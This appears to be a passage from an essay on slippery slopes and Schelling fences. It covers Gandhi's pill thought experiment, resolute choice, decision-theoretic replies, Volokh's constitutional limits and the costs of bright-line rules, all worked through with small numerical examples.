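Suppose one step crosses a conspicuous line, such as the first arrest without trial, and the next conspicuous line is eight steps further on. If the groups don't resist here, neither has a particular reason to expect the other to resist before that next line. Each would lose 8 × 0.5 = 4 by then, so it should resist now if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will. If there were no further line for twenty steps, each would lose 10, and a one-in-ten chance would be enough. The line is easier to defend because there is no other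 obvious place to stop. If the ruler expects both groups to defend it, he will stop just short of it.

#### Deterring an opponent

A commenter on *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* made a similar point about conflict. A defender wants to convince an attacker that it will fight for a position even if it would lose more by fighting than the position is worth. But every defender has a reason to say this, including those who plan to retreat. A conspicuous line makes the threat more believable, because a defender who abandons it can expect to lose everything up to the next such line.

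Suppose a bridge is worth 1 to a country and would cost 3 to defend. If the country would lose only the bridge by retreating, it would give it up. But if both sides expect the next stand to be at a range of hills, and the land in between is worth 8, the country would lose 9 by retreating, so it will fight for the bridge. An attacker who understands this may leave the bridge alone. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* quotes Schelling's general version, that a bargain must end at "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat".

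But a conspicuous line would not save the country in Fearon's model that loses its land slice by slice. Suppose the border runs along a famous river and the challenger demands half a percent of the land beyond it. Fighting now is worth 4 to the defender, while giving way now and fighting next year is worth 0.495 + 0.9 × 3.95 = 4.05. The defender does better by giving way, whatever the two countries have come to expect, so the challenger won't believe a threat to fight for the river.

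A conspicuous number also can't change where Gandhi stops if there are exactly a hundred pills, because his selves' preferences already determine that. It can help if the supply of pills is endless and each removes 1 percent of his remaining reluctance, because the selves then have to settle on one of six patterns of stopping places. But the most conspicuous pattern may be a poor one. "No pills at all" is more conspicuous than "four pills", and if all the selves settle on it, the original Gandhi will refuse the first pill.

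### Resolving to stop

Deposits are troublesome, and conspicuous lines aren't always available. It would be easier if a rational agent could just decide to stop and then do so. Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* explains that McClennen doesn't defend every such plan. He thinks resolution has an advantage when each of the agent's selves judges the result at least as good as what foresighted choice would bring. Resolution would help the viewer who watches nothing during her coffee break, for example, because at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

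Gandhi's fifth pill seems to pass this test, since each self involved would presumably rather end at 95 than at 96. No other stopping point passes, because the original Gandhi would rather take four pills than three, and none than six.

But the self at 95 would rather go on to 90, so he could keep the resolution only by acting against his present preferences. The paper argues that instrumental rationality can't require this, because it concerns how well people serve the ends they have at the time. The paper also rejects the idea that the selves are cooperating. If they are like separate people, the later self never agreed to the plan. He is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, unasked, in the hope of getting help in return. If the selves are one person, that person has changed his mind, and his new preferences replace the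 old ones.

The paper suggests that many ordinary temptations can be understood differently. The viewer may still really want to get back to work, and her wish for a second episode may misrepresent what she cares about. If so, she should stop after one simply because stopping serves her real aims. Gandhi can't use this argument, because the pills change what he really wants.

Resolution is more likely to work where preferences stay fixed. David Gauthier considers two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, although the one who is helped first would then do better by not returning the help. Gauthier thinks this farmer should keep his promise to return it if keeping the promise leaves him better off than if he had never made it. By this standard, the landowner's neighbour should keep a promise not to widen the path, since he would rather have a path than no path.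 If the landowner could tell that the neighbour reasoned this way, they wouldn't need a deposit. The middle class could likewise promise the elite not to introduce democracy.

However, once the path exists, the neighbour still prefers a road. An idealised agent chooses the option it prefers, so it would break the promise. Treating promise-keeping as part of rationality changes the assumptions that produced the slope.

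### Treating the slope as one decision

The commenter who thought that taking one step meant going all the way drew on timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as though its decision also settled the decisions of others who reason the same way. Gandhi at 100 and Gandhi at 95 face similar offers and think about them similarly, so the commenter concluded that the first choice is linked to all the others "acausally", meaning without one having to cause the next.

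Another commenter replied that the link is ordinary causation. Taking the first pills produces Gandhi at 95, who then takes more. A foresighted agent already considers everything its choice will cause, so it doesn't need a special theory to see the rest of the slope.

Treating the slope as one decision could even leave Gandhi worse off. If every self had to give the same answer, he could only take all the pills or none, and he would take none, whereas with foresight he gets $4 million and stops at 96. He could instead choose a single rule that gives different answers at different points, such as "accept until 95, then refuse". But Gandhi at 95 would prefer all the selves to follow "accept until 90, then refuse". The selves disagree about which plan to follow, as they did with resolute choice.

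The proposal would make more difference to the late-night player with the game by his bed, whose lapses don't cause one another. If he treated all 36 blocks as a single choice, he would go to bed at midnight, much as he would under Ainslie's personal rules. But he needs this remedy only because he is present-biased.

### Constitutional limits

Volokh proposes using constitutional rights to hold a line on the slope. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he considers voters who would support gun registration if they didn't fear confiscation. A constitutional right to own guns, so long as it still allowed some regulation, would make confiscation less likely, so these voters could support registration or at least oppose it less. A limit on government power can therefore make some legislation easier to pass.

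The three groups of voters deciding on public healthcare show how this could work. Without a limit, foresighted moderates vote healthcare down because food rules would follow. If the voters can first adopt a constitutional right to eat what they like, the moderates support it, since healthcare alone is worth 1 to them. The radicals also support it, although they favour food rules, because healthcare alone is worth 3 to them and they would otherwise get nothing. The opponents dislike food rules but vote against the right because it would let public healthcare pass.

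For this to work, the right has to be hard to repeal. Once healthcare exists, the opponents and radicals will both want food rules, and together they make up two-thirds of the voters, so repeal must require more than a two-thirds majority. The moderates must also trust the courts to enforce the right. If food rules would follow whenever the courts failed to do so, the moderates should vote for healthcare only if they think enforcement is more than 80 percent likely.

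It is less clear what would hold the courts and the government to the constitution. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin doubt that a clause requiring unanimous consent would bind groups that hold real power. In their example, the clause is meant to protect a constitutional monarchy by letting the elite veto democracy, but a middle class strong enough to introduce democracy without the elite's consent can ignore it. Adding vetoes can backfire even when they bind, as it did for the players dividing ten units of wealth.

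A constitution may help citizens coordinate the joint resistance that Weingast describes. A written limit gives them a line that each can expect the others to defend, and it can work without a higher authority to enforce it. But it won't help if one group gains from a violation and has no reason to worry about the next one.

Volokh also suggests compromises that give both sides something, so that neither looks like the clear winner. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* recommends this for slopes that depend on political momentum, where passing one measure makes others more likely to follow.

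### What fences cost

A fence may rule out steps that would have done no harm. The Volokh Conspiracy considers a presumption against even small changes where slopes are likely, unless the benefits are great. Suppose a legislature faces ten modest proposals, each worth 1. One of them would start a slide that does 20 in harm, but nobody can tell which. Accepting all ten would leave the legislature 10 worse off, so it is right to refuse them all, but it then loses the 9 that the harmless proposals would have brought.

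The easiest line to defend may be in the wrong place. Schelling notes that the outcomes of his games depended on something "fairly arbitrary". In one game, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree, without talking, on how to share a $25 tax. Most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally. A line that takes account of every relevant fact may be fairer, but people may not be able to coordinate on it. For the same reason, midnight is a better bedtime rule than 12:10, even for someone who could safely play for ten more minutes.

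Circumstances can also change after the fence is up. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a 2019 post, recommends fences for commitments whose benefits are slow and hard to measure, such as regular family dinners, but advises against them in volatile surroundings, because people may keep following a rule after forgetting what it was for. A commenter objected that fences often constrain a person whose values have changed without preventing the change. Gandhi's deposit does this to the self at 95. The original Gandhi has no reason to regret that unless he cares about his later self's wishes, but it still burdens the later self, who has to live with it.

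Finally, Volokh points out that a constitutional right meant to hold a line may end up moving it, because the right can change what judges and voters think. They may later reject even the modest measures that the right was meant to make acceptable. Guarantees of equal treatment can also create a slope if a court decides that a government that has done A must also do B. He suggests that courts can reduce this risk by deferring to legislatures about which cases are alike.

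Bans on Holocaust denial are a disputed example. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* argues that people can coordinate more easily to defend free speech for everyone than for everyone except Holocaust deniers. It also acknowledges that parts of Europe have had such bans for years without much trouble, perhaps because tradition has made the exception a new focal point. A commenter who had lived in a country with a ban reported that supporters of further restrictions were citing the ban as proof that such laws do no harm. Both accounts could be right about different countries, since a new line holds only where people expect one another to defend it.
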